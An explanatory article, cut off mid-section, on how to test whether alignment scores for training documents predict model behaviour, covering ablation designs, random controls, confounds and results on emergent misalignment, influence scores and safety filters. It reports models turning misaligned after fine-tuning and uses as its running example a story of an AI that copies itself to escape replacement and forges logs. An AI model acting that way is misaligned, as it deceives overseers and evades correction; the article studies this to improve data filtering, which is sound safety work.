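# Testing document alignment scores by training models on the scored data

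## What document alignment scores are and why they need a training test

A document alignment score predicts how good or bad a piece of text would be for the behavior of an AI system that learned from it. An aligned system acts as its developers and users intend and does not deceive them, grab resources or resist correction. The scoring criteria are written down in an alignment rubric. A language model, called the judge, usually does the scoring because a training corpus can contain billions of web pages, too many for people to read.

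Suppose a rubric contains this criterion: "Grade from 0 to 5 how far the document shows an AI system deceiving the people in charge of it and getting away with it." The document to be scored is a short story from a fan-fiction site. In it, a warehouse-scheduling program learns that its owners plan to replace it, copies itself to a rented server, forges the incriminating log, and is never caught. The judge receives the criterion and the story, writes a line or two of reasoning, and returns a 5. It might return a 1 for a news item about an airline whose chatbot misquoted the refund rules, and a 0 for a soup recipe.

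Developers can use such grades to filter the training data, dropping the worst-scoring documents (the flagged documents) before training starts. They can also upsample, repeating the best-scoring documents or adding similar ones so that these make up a larger share of the training data.

The judge rarely grades the whole corpus, since that would cost too much. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) show the usual alternative in *The FineWeb Datasets*, though their rubric measures educational value rather than alignment. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. Then they trained a much smaller classifier to predict those grades, ran it over 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. So a page's score is often a smaller model's estimate of how the judge would apply the rubric.

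### Where in training the text does its work

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Midtraining comes late in building this base model and uses a smaller, more carefully selected mix of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations and often by reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. More generally, fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a small dataset, and researchers often do it for a single experiment.

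The training stages differ greatly in size. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained their models on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. Post-training used 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

Much of the current interest in scoring data for alignment goes back to a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on matters unrelated to programming. Broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples is called emergent misalignment. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* that benign versions of the same datasets do not have a comparable effect, so the extra training alone cannot be the cause.

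Tice and colleagues raise a related worry about pretraining. If most web text about AI depicts scheming machines, as the warehouse story does, a model told to act as an AI assistant may behave like those machines.

### Three claims about a score

Someone who presents an alignment score may be claiming any of three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The most modest is label agreement, which means that the grades match what careful readers find in the text. People can check this without training a model by grading a sample of documents and comparing their grades with the judge's. Most readers would presumably agree that the warehouse story shows an AI system deceiving its owners and getting away with it.

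A further claim, about training effect, is that the grades predict how a model's behavior changes when the documents are added to its training data or removed from it. The readers' agreement doesn't show whether a model with a thousand such stories in its training data would be more inclined to forge a log.

The claim a developer cares about most is pipeline benefit, which means that using the score improves the finished assistant, after all of post-training, without reducing its abilities too much. Post-training might remove an inclination to forge logs anyway. Removing the stories might also leave a model worse at recognizing deception in others.

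### Why agreement with readers is not enough

A document's grade depends only on the document, but its training effect also depends on the model and the rest of the training data. Paulo and colleagues found that models from different families broadly agree on which fine-tuning examples are harmful. The examples that misalign them most differ from family to family, however, so no single set of grades could be exactly right for all of them.

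A document can look more or less harmful than its effect on a model trained on it. Text that looks harmless can make a model misaligned, as Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) showed in *Knowingly Wrong* by fine-tuning a model on answers that were false but contained nothing harmful. With arithmetic word problems, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. The researchers then built datasets around false versions of recent news events and screened them for harmful content. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, and a language-model judge scoring harm flagged at most 1.2%. Both screens worked on openly harmful medical and financial advice, flagging 76% to 99% of it.

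These screens graded documents for harm. An alignment rubric with a criterion for falsehood would have caught more, but it might still have missed important differences between documents that assert the same falsehood. The researchers wrote up each false fact in two ways, and for 11 of the 12 facts, one version misaligned the model more than the other.

Text that looks sinister can have very little effect on a model trained on it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated internal features linked to misaligned personas. They used language models to score the candidates for misalignment, then fine-tuned chat models on the top 1,000. The misalignment rate, meaning the share of answers that an evaluation counts as misaligned, never rose above 4.58%, and in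 that worst case about a third of the answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on synthetic question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents raised the rate to 10.42%, with far less incoherence. A high score for sinister content was therefore a poor guide to a document's effect in this setting. The documents could still be harmful in pretraining, since the experiment only fine-tuned finished assistants, for which web prose is an awkward format.

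For pretraining, the clearest comparison concerns text quality. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared filters against human labels for 499 documents, using the majority vote of three people per document. A filter that used a language model to judge each document agreed with people best, at about 82% on a scale where 50% is chance. Several simple word-based classifiers reached about 73%. Yet the model trained on the language model's selection scored about 28.5% on a set of benchmarks, while several of the simple classifiers produced models that scored above 31%. Across the filters, agreement with people was not visibly related to the quality of the resulting model. Something similar can happen with misalignment. In one fine-tuning experiment by Paulo and colleagues, the detector that was better at identifying bad advice was less effective as a filter.

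Reading the data still gives some information about training effects. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading language models to predict, from a fine-tuning dataset and a description of the target model, whether a given kind of misbehavior would increase. The models' ranking accuracy was between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Accuracy rose to 0.80 when the researchers statistically combined a language model's rating of the dataset with how often that misbehavior had appeared in earlier training runs and how prone the target model already was to it. But they needed the outcomes of real training runs to learn how much weight to give the rating.

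A training effect also doesn't guarantee a benefit once the model has gone through the full training pipeline. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining and midtraining. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, their model chose the misaligned option on 9% of test questions, against 34% for a model trained without those documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a test of this approach on a model similar to o4-mini, with documents from the same collection used in midtraining, followed by post-training for reasoning. Differences appeared on questions close to the documents but faded in realistic conversations and agent tasks. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which reviews several such experiments, calls the evidence on robustness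 to post-training mixed.

### The basic experiment

The way to test whether a score predicts a training effect is an ablation, a machine-learning experiment that changes or removes one component and measures the effect on the whole. Here, that component is the training data. Penedo and colleagues describe their ablation models as identical except for the data they were trained on, with the same size, settings and number of tokens. The procedure for an alignment score has five steps.

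1. Score every document in a corpus under the rubric.
2. Select documents by score, for instance the worst tenth, to remove or to add.
3. Train matched models, one for each version of the data. Each version is an arm of the experiment, and one arm should lose or gain the same amount of text chosen at random.
4. Measure how the trained models behave, on tests that played no part in the scoring.
5. Compare the arms, and check that the difference is larger than the one between two runs of the same recipe.

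For a removal test the comparison fits in a line. Let D be the full data, F the flagged documents, R a random selection of the same size, and M the misalignment rate of a model trained on what remains. The quantity of interest is

M(D without F) − M(D without R).

A negative value means that removing the flagged documents helped more than removing random ones. Without the random arm, it would be unclear whether an improvement came from using the score to choose documents or from the smaller dataset.

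Chen and colleagues ran a small version of this test using fine-tuning. They took 1,000 conversations that had already passed content moderation from UltraChat, a public collection, and made four versions: the full set, a random half, a set cleaned by an ordinary classifier, and a set cleaned with the help of their forecasts. They fine-tuned the same models on each version with the same settings, then gave them multiple-choice questions that each had exactly one misaligned answer. The forecast-based version added the least misalignment on all four models, though it tied with the classifier on one. The random half did worst on three of the four, which suggests that using less data isn't enough to reduce misalignment. Results were mixed when they compared the forecast-based version with one made by randomly deleting the same number of conversations.

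### Origins in toxicity and quality filtering

Researchers trained models on scored text before alignment scores existed. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues pretrained small models on text together with scores for human preferences. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) reports that these models, which had around 100 million parameters, were less toxic than models corrected only in fine-tuning.

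The same year, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently selected data for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. Removing text that a classifier scored as toxic made the models produce less toxic language, but it also made them worse at recognizing it. Removing low-quality text improved most benchmark results and raised toxic output. Oddly, so did removing the highest-quality text. The researchers concluded that such effects are hard to predict from the documents' characteristics. They also warned that "toxic" in their study meant only that a document had triggered the classifier, whether or not a human reader would call it toxic.

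FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational documents that Penedo and colleagues published in 2024, introduced the now common combination of a rubric, a language-model judge, a classifier that takes little compute, and a final training test. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, a model trained on the selection scored 37%, compared with 33% for one trained on the unselected data. On ARC, a set of science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%.

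*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their FineWeb-Edu scores in all 26 subject areas examined. On pages chosen because rewriting had changed their scores the most, human annotators using the same rubric gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the language model did. A score can evidently be useful for training while partly measuring something outside its rubric, in this case style.

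### Which scores have had a training test

Toxicity and quality scores have been tested in pretraining, but there has been little testing of scores closer to alignment. Maini and colleagues come nearest in form, with a rubric from 0 to 5 that language models applied to web text. But the rubric grades how harmful the content is, not its expected effect on a model's alignment. Their main result, a fall in successful attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, also combines filtering with rewritten documents, refusal dialogues and special tags, so it is little evidence of what the score does by itself.

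In 2025 Anthropic tested a classifier for dangerous weapons knowledge in two ways. It measured the classifier's accuracy against labels, then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. These experiments tested a score for hazardous knowledge, so they don't show whether a score can identify text that shapes a model's behavior.

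Tice and colleagues studied model behavior, but their filter was a blocklist of terms that removed most discussion of AI, both good and bad. The documents they added were written for the study, and no judge ranked existing text. The work on forecasts and on influence scores, which use gradients to estimate how much each training example changes a behavior, is about fine-tuning.

Few researchers have tested alignment scores directly by having a judge grade pretraining documents under an alignment rubric and then training models on the scored data. One reason is the amount of computing required. Vetter and colleagues identify filtering or adding their documents during pretraining or midtraining as the next experiment, but write that it was beyond their computing budget. A single run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing time on H100s, a type of data-center chip.

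## Choosing which models to train and compare

Some scores identify the worst documents well but rank the rest poorly. Others may be useful for choosing which documents to add, but not for choosing what to remove. Whether a training test reveals these limitations depends on which models it compares. Researchers have mostly used four designs: removing the flagged documents, training only on selected documents, training on separate score bands, and adding high- or low-scoring documents to a fixed dataset.

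In the formulas below, D is again the full dataset and M is the misalignment rate, averaged over runs. A higher score means a worse document, as with the 0-to-5 criterion on which the warehouse story scored 5. W(q) is the worst-scoring fraction q of the data, B(q) is the best-scoring fraction q, and R(q) is a random selection of the same size. For example, W(0.2) is the worst-scoring fifth.

### Removing documents

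In this notation, the removal contrast from the basic experiment is

M(D without W(q)) − M(D without R(q)).

If the score is valid, the result is negative. Removing the other end of the ranking gives a second contrast,

M(D without B(q)) − M(D without R(q)),

which should be positive, because the documents that remain are worse on average. Some researchers subtract one filtered arm from the other and report the gap, M(D without B(q)) − M(D without W(q)). The gap is larger than either contrast and easier to detect, but it doesn't show which end of the ranking produced it.

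Removal is the closest design to what a developer does with a filter. It needs the random arm for comparison because deleting documents at random can work better than filtering them, as Chen and colleagues found when they tested their forecast-based filter on GPT-4.1. The weakness of removal is that the model may learn the same thing from the remaining data. If a corpus holds ten thousand stories about deceptive machines and the filter catches half of them, the other half may be enough to have the same effect.

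Removing flagged documents can have a large effect even when they are a small part of real training data. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) worked with the 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers used in post-training OLMo 2 7B, an open model. They ranked the pairs by how closely each one's effect on the model's internal activations matched an unwanted behavior, then retrained without the top 30,000, about 8% of the data. The rate of harmful responses fell by more than 60%, to 2.9%. In another arm, they kept those pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and the rate fell to 1.7%. Rankings by a language-model judge and by gradients gave smaller reductions. The swap has no equivalent for web pages, but it is a useful extra arm for preference data because it reverses which answers the model is trained to prefer without changing the amount or topic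 of the text.

### Training only on selected documents

The second design discards everything except the selection:

M(W(q)) − M(R(q)), which should be positive, and

M(B(q)) − M(R(q)), which should be negative.

No other documents dilute the selected ones here, so effects tend to be large, and with a small q the runs take little compute. The design can also reveal harmful examples in a dataset that seems harmless as a whole. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on datasets that were half ordinary answers and half bad ones, and had a judge grade how "evil" the models' answers were from 0 to 100. Training on a full set of secure and insecure code gave a score of only about 1, while training on just the examples with the highest influence scores gave a score roughly ten times as high. A removal test on the same code could have lowered the score by only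 about 1 point.

Running only one of the two contrasts is risky. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmless-looking examples at a time and measured how often it then complied with harmful requests. With 100 random examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, the rate was 13.0%. With the 100 whose gradients most resembled those of known harmful examples, it was 46.6%. The 100 at the opposite end of the ranking gave 53.1%, so the score looks successful only when the top of the ranking is compared with random examples. On Dolly, another public set, the order was backwards, with 4.9% for the top of the ranking and 47.9% for the bottom.

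The researchers then changed the score to also account for similarity to safe answers. On Alpaca, the rates became 66.5% for the top examples and 3.8% for the bottom ones, as expected from a valid score. On Dolly, they became 53.3% and 17.5%. The bottom Dolly examples still did worse than random ones (8.2%), though the rate varied a lot between runs.

Removing the worst-scoring 80% of documents leaves the same dataset as selecting the best-scoring 20%, so a strict enough filter amounts to selection. Maini and colleagues filtered this strictly when they pretrained a model only on web text that their harmfulness rubric graded 0, the safest grade. After some harmless fine-tuning, attacks on this model succeeded 43.8% of the time, against 38.8% for a model pretrained on the raw data. They argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. But they compared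 the safe subset with the whole raw dataset rather than with a random subset of equal size, so training on less text could also have contributed.

Fine-tuning on a small selection of the data can preserve a model's abilities surprisingly well. Kowal and colleagues kept only the 5% of a public conversation dataset that one of their less compute-intensive methods ranked safest. The resulting model followed instructions as well as one trained on the whole set, scoring 67 on the same benchmark, and its "evil" score was 0.8, compared with about 2.3 for the model trained on everything. A base model pretrained on only the best 5% of the web would be much more unusual, and its behavior would be weak evidence of how a model trained on all of the web behaves.

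### Training on separate score bands

Tests at the two extremes leave the middle of the ranking unexamined. A few very harmful documents at one end and a few protective ones at the other would be enough to pass them, even if the score ordered everything in between at random. To check the middle, sort the data by score and cut it into K equal bands, S₁ to S_K, from best to worst. Then train a model on each and compute

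M(S_k) − M(R(1/K)) for each band k.

With a valid score, the values rise from negative to positive as k increases. The whole curve is worth reporting because, in a plain average of the steps from one band to the next, the middle bands cancel out of the sum and leave only M(S_K) − M(S₁).

The middle of the score range matters most to a developer who wants to weight documents by score instead of dropping those above a threshold. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about text quality. Its upsampling gives a different weight to each narrow quality tier, so the classifier has to rank documents reliably across its whole range. For an alignment rubric with six grades, ten equal bands would be artificial because they would split many documents with the same grade at random. It makes more sense to use the grades as bands and compare each with a random sample of the same size.

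### Adding documents

An addition test starts from a fixed dataset D and adds documents from a separate pool, or extra copies of documents already in D:

M(D plus W) − M(D plus R), which should be positive, and

M(D plus B) − M(D plus R), which should be negative.

Here W, B and R are selections of equal size from the pool. This design suits a developer who plans to upsample good documents. The judge's mistakes have different consequences than in a removal test, because each wrongly chosen document takes up room in a fairly small added set. Tice and colleagues tested both directions, with synthetic documents about misaligned AI in some arms and about well-behaved AI in others.

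The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a design for comparing several scores. Its researchers used each of several quality classifiers to divide the same English web corpus into tiers. They then repeated the better tiers more often, keeping the repetition schedule, average repetition and total amount of text the same for every classifier. They trained a series of models of increasing size on each resulting dataset. The datasets differed only in how the classifiers had ranked the documents. The same design could compare two candidate alignment rubrics.

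Even if adding a document to the training data changes a model, removing it may not. Adding a thousand copies of the warehouse story might change a model noticeably, even if removing the single copy in the original corpus changes nothing.

### Unequal influence among examples of bad advice

Paulo and colleagues ran the first three designs on the same data, and the same score looked different depending on the design. They fine-tuned models and used influence scores and a harmfulness classifier instead of an alignment rubric.

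The researchers used three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education. They took 5,900 examples from each for fine-tuning and held back 100. The main model was a version of OLMo 3 7B that had already been fine-tuned somewhat as an assistant. After a single pass through the data, each fine-tuned model gave ten answers to each of 44 questions, most of them far from the training topic. A judge, Qwen 3 32B, graded the answers from 0 to 9 for alignment, and grades below 3 counted as misaligned. The judge rated more than 95% of the model's answers as aligned before this fine-tuning. The researchers trained 12 models for each filtering condition, one for each combination of four random initializations and three orderings of the data.

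An influence score estimates how a behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more. Suppose that training minimizes the average loss over n examples, and add a small extra weight ε to the loss of one example z. Kowal and colleagues derive how the trained weights θ respond:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The gradient ∇ℓ(z) is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and describes how strongly the rest of the data resists a move in each direction. If φ(θ) measures the behavior of interest, the chain rule gives

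influence of z = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Removing the example corresponds to changing its weight by ε = −1/n. The derivation assumes a loss function with a single minimum, which large neural networks don't have, and it holds exactly only for tiny changes in weight. Influence scores are therefore predictions too, and need to be tested by training models as much as a judge's grades do.

Paulo and colleagues defined φ using the misaligned model's answers, weighted by the judge's grades so that aligned and misaligned answers counted in opposite directions. Computing H exactly would have taken far too much computation, so they approximated it with EK-FAC. A simpler score, the cosine similarity between gradients, did nearly as well.

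The comparison score came from WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses. It labeled all the bad advice as unsafe, so the researchers ranked the examples by the probabilities behind the labels. Models trained on all the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, and removing a random fifth of the data barely changed this. The other removals had these results:

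| Fifth of the career advice removed | Ranked by influence score | Ranked by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked most harmful | about 40% | no significant change from 45% |
| Ranked least harmful | almost 55% | about 47% |

The two removal contrasts are about −5 and +10 percentage points for influence scores, and about 0 and +2 for WildGuard. Someone who had removed only WildGuard's worst fifth would have concluded that its ranking doesn't predict training effects.

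Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by score, cut it into tenths and trained a separate model on each tenth. When they ranked the data by influence, training on the bottom tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points below that of a random tenth, and training on the top tenth produced a rate about 20 points above it. The rates in between rose along the ranking, with a few exceptions. Misalignment also rose along WildGuard's ranking, though usually less steeply. WildGuard's scores therefore did contain information about training effects, but the removal test was too weak to detect it.

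Redundancy in the data probably explains the difference, because when many examples teach the same thing, the ones left after filtering make up for most of those removed. Fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate by at least 40 points. If each example had contributed an equal, separate share, removing a random fifth would have lowered the rate by about 8 points, but it lowered it by almost nothing. Training on a random 5% of the data even produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. The results hardly changed when the researchers repeated the remaining examples to replace the missing ones, so the number of training steps does not explain the difference.

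Training only on selected examples again produced large differences. One selection of 5% of the data led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another to only 20%. The researchers also trained on 1% of the data, repeated to keep the number of updates the same. The top 1% by influence reproduced most of the misalignment, while the bottom 1% hardly raised it. Part of the difference reflects how well the models learned the narrow training task. Models trained on the least influential fifth also gave bad advice on the training topic less often, slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%.

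One part of the study resembles a test of an alignment rubric. A language-model judge graded the training examples for wrongness, potential for harm, vulnerability of the user, subtlety and confidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence. But choosing training data by these grades changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence scores. The influence scores had some advantage, because the researchers computed them from the same questions they later used to measure misalignment. This advantage seems to have been small, since scores computed from half of the questions worked about as well on the full set.

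### Why near-perfect detection made no better filter

WildGuard was built to tell harmful text from harmless text, but those datasets couldn't test this because they contained only bad advice. So Paulo and colleagues also made a dataset of half good and half bad advice.

The AUC (area under the curve) is a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example receives a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. WildGuard reached 0.9998, so it put about two pairs in 10,000 in the wrong order. The influence scores reached 0.9171, or about one wrong pair in 12.

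But when the researchers removed the top fifth of the data under each score and retrained, the models trained on the influence-filtered data were slightly less misaligned than those trained on the WildGuard-filtered data.

This is less surprising given how much bad advice each filter removed. Half of the data was bad advice, and each filter removed the fifth of the data it scored highest. All of WildGuard's top fifth was bad advice, as was 96% of the top fifth by influence. Bad advice therefore made up 37.5% of the data left after WildGuard filtering and 38.5% after influence filtering. With the amounts so close, the result depended on which bad advice was removed, and the influence scores had picked out the more damaging examples. AUC doesn't measure this difference, because it treats all bad examples as equally bad.

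The result also depends on the fraction of data removed. If both filters had removed half of the data, WildGuard would presumably have done better, because it would have removed nearly all the bad advice while the influence filter would have left much of it in.

### Whether the ranking carries over to other models

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned ten more models to see how much a ranking depends on the model. These came from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. All of them became misaligned when trained on the bad advice. In every model, removing the most influential fifth of the data led to less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth, as long as the influence scores came from that same model.

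The models' rankings of the examples agreed only partly. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.75 to 0.85 between two runs of the same model. Between different models, it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on the car advice, and some pairs were negatively correlated on the career and education advice.

Filtering OLMo's training data with other models' influence scores also worked, but the gap between removing the top and bottom fifths was generally smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Using scores from a model in the same family didn't clearly help. The best substitute sometimes came from another family, and one model's scores could work well for a second model even when the second model's scores didn't work well for the first.

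Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, were more successful at transferring scores. They computed gradients on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the resulting filter made larger Qwen, Llama and Olmo models safer. The filter targeted a general weakening of safety training rather than emergent misalignment, where their transfer results were inconsistent. In those tests, they used gradients to distinguish insecure code from secure code by comparing both with harmful answers. When they switched to another model's harmful answers, the AUC fell slightly for a Mistral model, from 0.865 to 0.832, but for a Qwen model it fell from 0.604 to 0.247, well below chance.

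A good result for an alignment score on one model is weak evidence that the score will work on another model, especially when the behavior is a side effect of the training data rather than something the data states directly.

### How much to remove

Most removal tests use a single fraction. Reddy and colleagues varied it, and their results show how far the choice can influence the verdict. Their data was Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset of 939,343 examples. In one filter, a judge, Qwen 3 8B, graded every example under the 0-to-5 harmfulness rubric of Maini and colleagues. The other filter ranked examples by how closely their gradients matched those of a reference set of unsafe responses. The researchers removed increasing fractions under each ranking and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B three times per condition. This table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded against the resulting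 models:

| Share of data removed | Judge's filter | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

The judge's filter helped at levels up to 10%, and the gradient filter at levels up to 20%. At 40%, neither made the model safer than training on the unfiltered data did. Testing only at 20% would have made the judge's grades look worthless, and testing only at 40% would have made both filters look worthless.

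The evidence for a fall is stronger for the gradient filter than for the judge. The gradient filter's fall of almost 8 points at 20% is about five times its standard error, while the judge's fall of 3 points at 10% is less than one and a half times its standard error and could easily be chance.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that once the filter removed more than 10% of the data, the judge could no longer find examples that weaken safety and began to remove harmless-looking ones that support it. Another possible explanation is that a rubric with six grades produces many ties, which they broke at random. The judge's 20% filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven subsets, which covered mathematics, code, tables, science and synthetic tasks. The gradient filter removed between 8% and 21% of the same subsets. A random draw among tied examples would produce losses as even as the judge's.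 If that is what happened, only about 5% of the dataset had a grade bad enough to stand out, and most of what the judge's filter removed beyond that point was a random sample.

The random-deletion result fits this reading. Deleting a random 20% of the data gave an attack success rate of 40.0%, close to the 39.0% for the judge's filter, while the gradient filter's rate was almost 10 points lower. The researchers ran random deletion only at 20%, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise at 40% deletion came from poor selection and how much from having less data.

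They repeated the 20% arms on three other models, which shows how much the choice of baseline matters:

| Model | Full data | Random 20% removed | Judge's worst 20% removed | Gradient filter's worst 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

On the Qwen model, the judge's filter shows no benefit over the full data but is almost 5 points better than random deletion. On the larger Llama model, it is 3 points better than the full data but only 1 point better than random deletion. The gradient filter beats both baselines on every model.

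### A minimum set of arms

If a developer wants to use an alignment score as a filter, the test seems to need at least six arms to support a conclusion.

1. The full data. This arm shows whether filtering is better than doing nothing, and whether the model misbehaves often enough for a reduction to be visible.
2. The data without its worst-scoring fraction q. This is the filter itself.
3. The data without a random fraction q. Subtracting this arm from the previous one isolates the effect of choosing by score.
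4. The data without its best-scoring fraction q. If this also lowers the misalignment rate, the score is probably picking out something unusual at both ends, as the first score of He and colleagues did. Where the data is redundant, this arm may also show a clearer effect than the filter does: in the career advice, removing the least influential fifth moved the rate twice as far as removing the most influential one.
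5. The data without a larger worst-scoring fraction, perhaps two to four times q. The best threshold is unknown in advance, and a filter can look good at 10% and useless at 20%.
6. The data without a random fraction of that larger size. Without this arm, a decline at the higher threshold has no clear cause.

The choice of q should depend on how the grades are distributed. If the judge marks 4% of the corpus as clearly bad, the first threshold should be near 4%, because more than half of the documents removed by a 10% filter would be ones that the judge could barely tell apart.

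A developer who plans to upsample needs addition arms instead, which train on the full data plus extra copies of the best-scoring, random or worst-scoring documents. A developer who plans to weight documents across the whole scale needs to train a separate model on each of several score bands. Three bands (best, middle and worst) are enough to show whether the middle band's results fall between the other two. Comparing bands takes much less compute in fine-tuning than in pretraining, but getting the expected order in fine-tuning doesn't show that pretraining would produce it too.

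If the budget covers only three arms, they should be the first three. Any money left after all six is probably best spent repeating the second and third with a model from another family, because Paulo and colleagues' rankings agreed poorly from one model to the next.

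## Ruling out the amount, topic and quality of the data

Filtering documents by one score also changes other properties of the data. Suppose a developer removes every document that scored 5 for successful deception by an AI system. This removes the warehouse story, along with a lot of other fan fiction, much of the corpus's text about AI, and probably some clumsy prose. If a model trained on the remaining data misbehaves less, the reason could be the removal of successful deception, but it could also be that the data is smaller, contains less fiction and less text about AI, or is better written.

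Filtering documents by alignment score can change the amount, topic and quality of the training data. These changes are confounds because they could explain the filter's apparent effect. Training a model on a random sample of the same size controls only for the amount of data. Topic and quality need their own controls, and every control has a side effect.

| What else the filter changes | Control | Side effect of the control |
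|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Remove the same amount at random | Topic, format and quality still differ between the arms |
| Number of training steps | Refill the dataset so that all arms train equally long | Refilling means repeating documents or finding new ones |
| Repetition | Repeat equally often in every arm, or refill with new documents | New documents need scoring and filtering too |
| Length of documents | Match tokens instead of documents | Arms with equal tokens can hold different numbers of documents |
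| Topic | Remove random documents from the same topics | This hides any harm that comes from the topic itself |
| Format | Keep the same share of articles, dialogues and lists | A format that is nearly always flagged leaves little to compare with |
| Writing quality | Compare documents with similar quality scores | The quality score may itself penalize unpleasant content |
| Tone | Add an arm with the same tone but other content | Subject and genre usually change as well |

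### Shrinking the dataset or refilling it

If a filter removes a fifth of a 10-billion-token corpus, the simplest choice is to train on the 8 billion tokens that remain. The model then takes 20% fewer training steps, each of which updates its weights on one batch of text. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and many training recipes lower it over the course of the run, so a shorter run lowers it faster. A model trained on 8 billion tokens drawn at random from the corpus shares these changes, which makes it a fair comparison for the filtered one, while a model trained on the full corpus does not. In image generation, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) made a size-matched comparison in *No Safe Dose*. They trained one model on 769,000 images that four safety classifiers had all passed and another on an equally large random sample of images that one of the classifiers had passed.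 The stricter filter lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 15.3% to 13.8%.

Another choice is to keep the number of steps constant by repeating some of the remaining documents until the dataset is back at 10 billion tokens. If the filter removes a fraction q, the model trains on each remaining document 1/(1 − q) times on average. That is 1.25 times when q is 0.2, which is unlikely to matter much, but 20 times when q is 0.95, which may lead the model to start memorizing individual documents. The random arm needs the same amount of repetition. Repetition is also a problem in addition tests. Friedrich and colleagues raised the share of unsafe images in some arms by duplicating the ones they had, and they point out that this also evened out the mix of unsafe categories.

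The last option is to fill the gap with new documents from a reserve. These must pass the filter too, so filling a gap of 2 billion tokens means scoring about 2.5 billion. Removing documents at random and replacing them with random new ones produces another random sample of the same corpus, so the full-data arm can double as the random control, which saves a training run. Refilling with new text also comes closest to what a developer would do in pretraining, where web text is plentiful and the computing budget limits how much the model can use.

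Fine-tuning datasets are usually too small to have a reserve, but their size makes it practical to test both shrinking and repeating. If the two give the same result, as they nearly did for Paulo and colleagues, the number of training steps probably doesn't matter.

### The UltraChat comparison

In their UltraChat experiment, Chen and colleagues filtered fine-tuning data by forecasts rather than by an alignment rubric. The experiment shows how much the choice of random control can matter.

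In each round of filtering, a language model summarizes the patterns in the dataset and forecasts how likely training on the data is to increase each kind of misbehavior. A classifier then reads each row together with the forecasts and drops the rows that show one of the predicted behaviors. The rounds stop once no forecast is higher than it would be for harmless data. Nobody chooses the number of rows to remove in advance, so researchers can't set up a random arm that removes the same number until the filter has finished.

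The forecast-based filter kept 756 of 1,000 UltraChat conversations. A plain classifier, which read the conversations without the forecasts, kept 891. The random control in the main comparison kept 500.

That control removed 500 rows, while the forecast-based filter removed 244. If the random half produces a more misaligned model, the cause could be either that the filter removed the right rows or that the random arm had a third less training data. With the three passes over the data in the researchers' standard recipe, the model in the filtered arm would have trained on 2,268 conversations and the model in the random arm on 1,500. The random half can show only whether halving the data is enough to reduce misalignment.

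The comparison between the two filters has the same weakness, because the plain classifier removed only 109 rows. A fair test of the classifier would need another random arm that keeps 891 rows. Each filter needs its own control unless the filters all remove the same amount.

Chen and colleagues then ran the right control for their own filter by deleting 244 rows at random and fine-tuning with the same recipe. The table shows how much misalignment each version of the data added, in percentage points. They averaged the increase in misaligned choices across 15 kinds of misbehavior, counting any decrease as zero.

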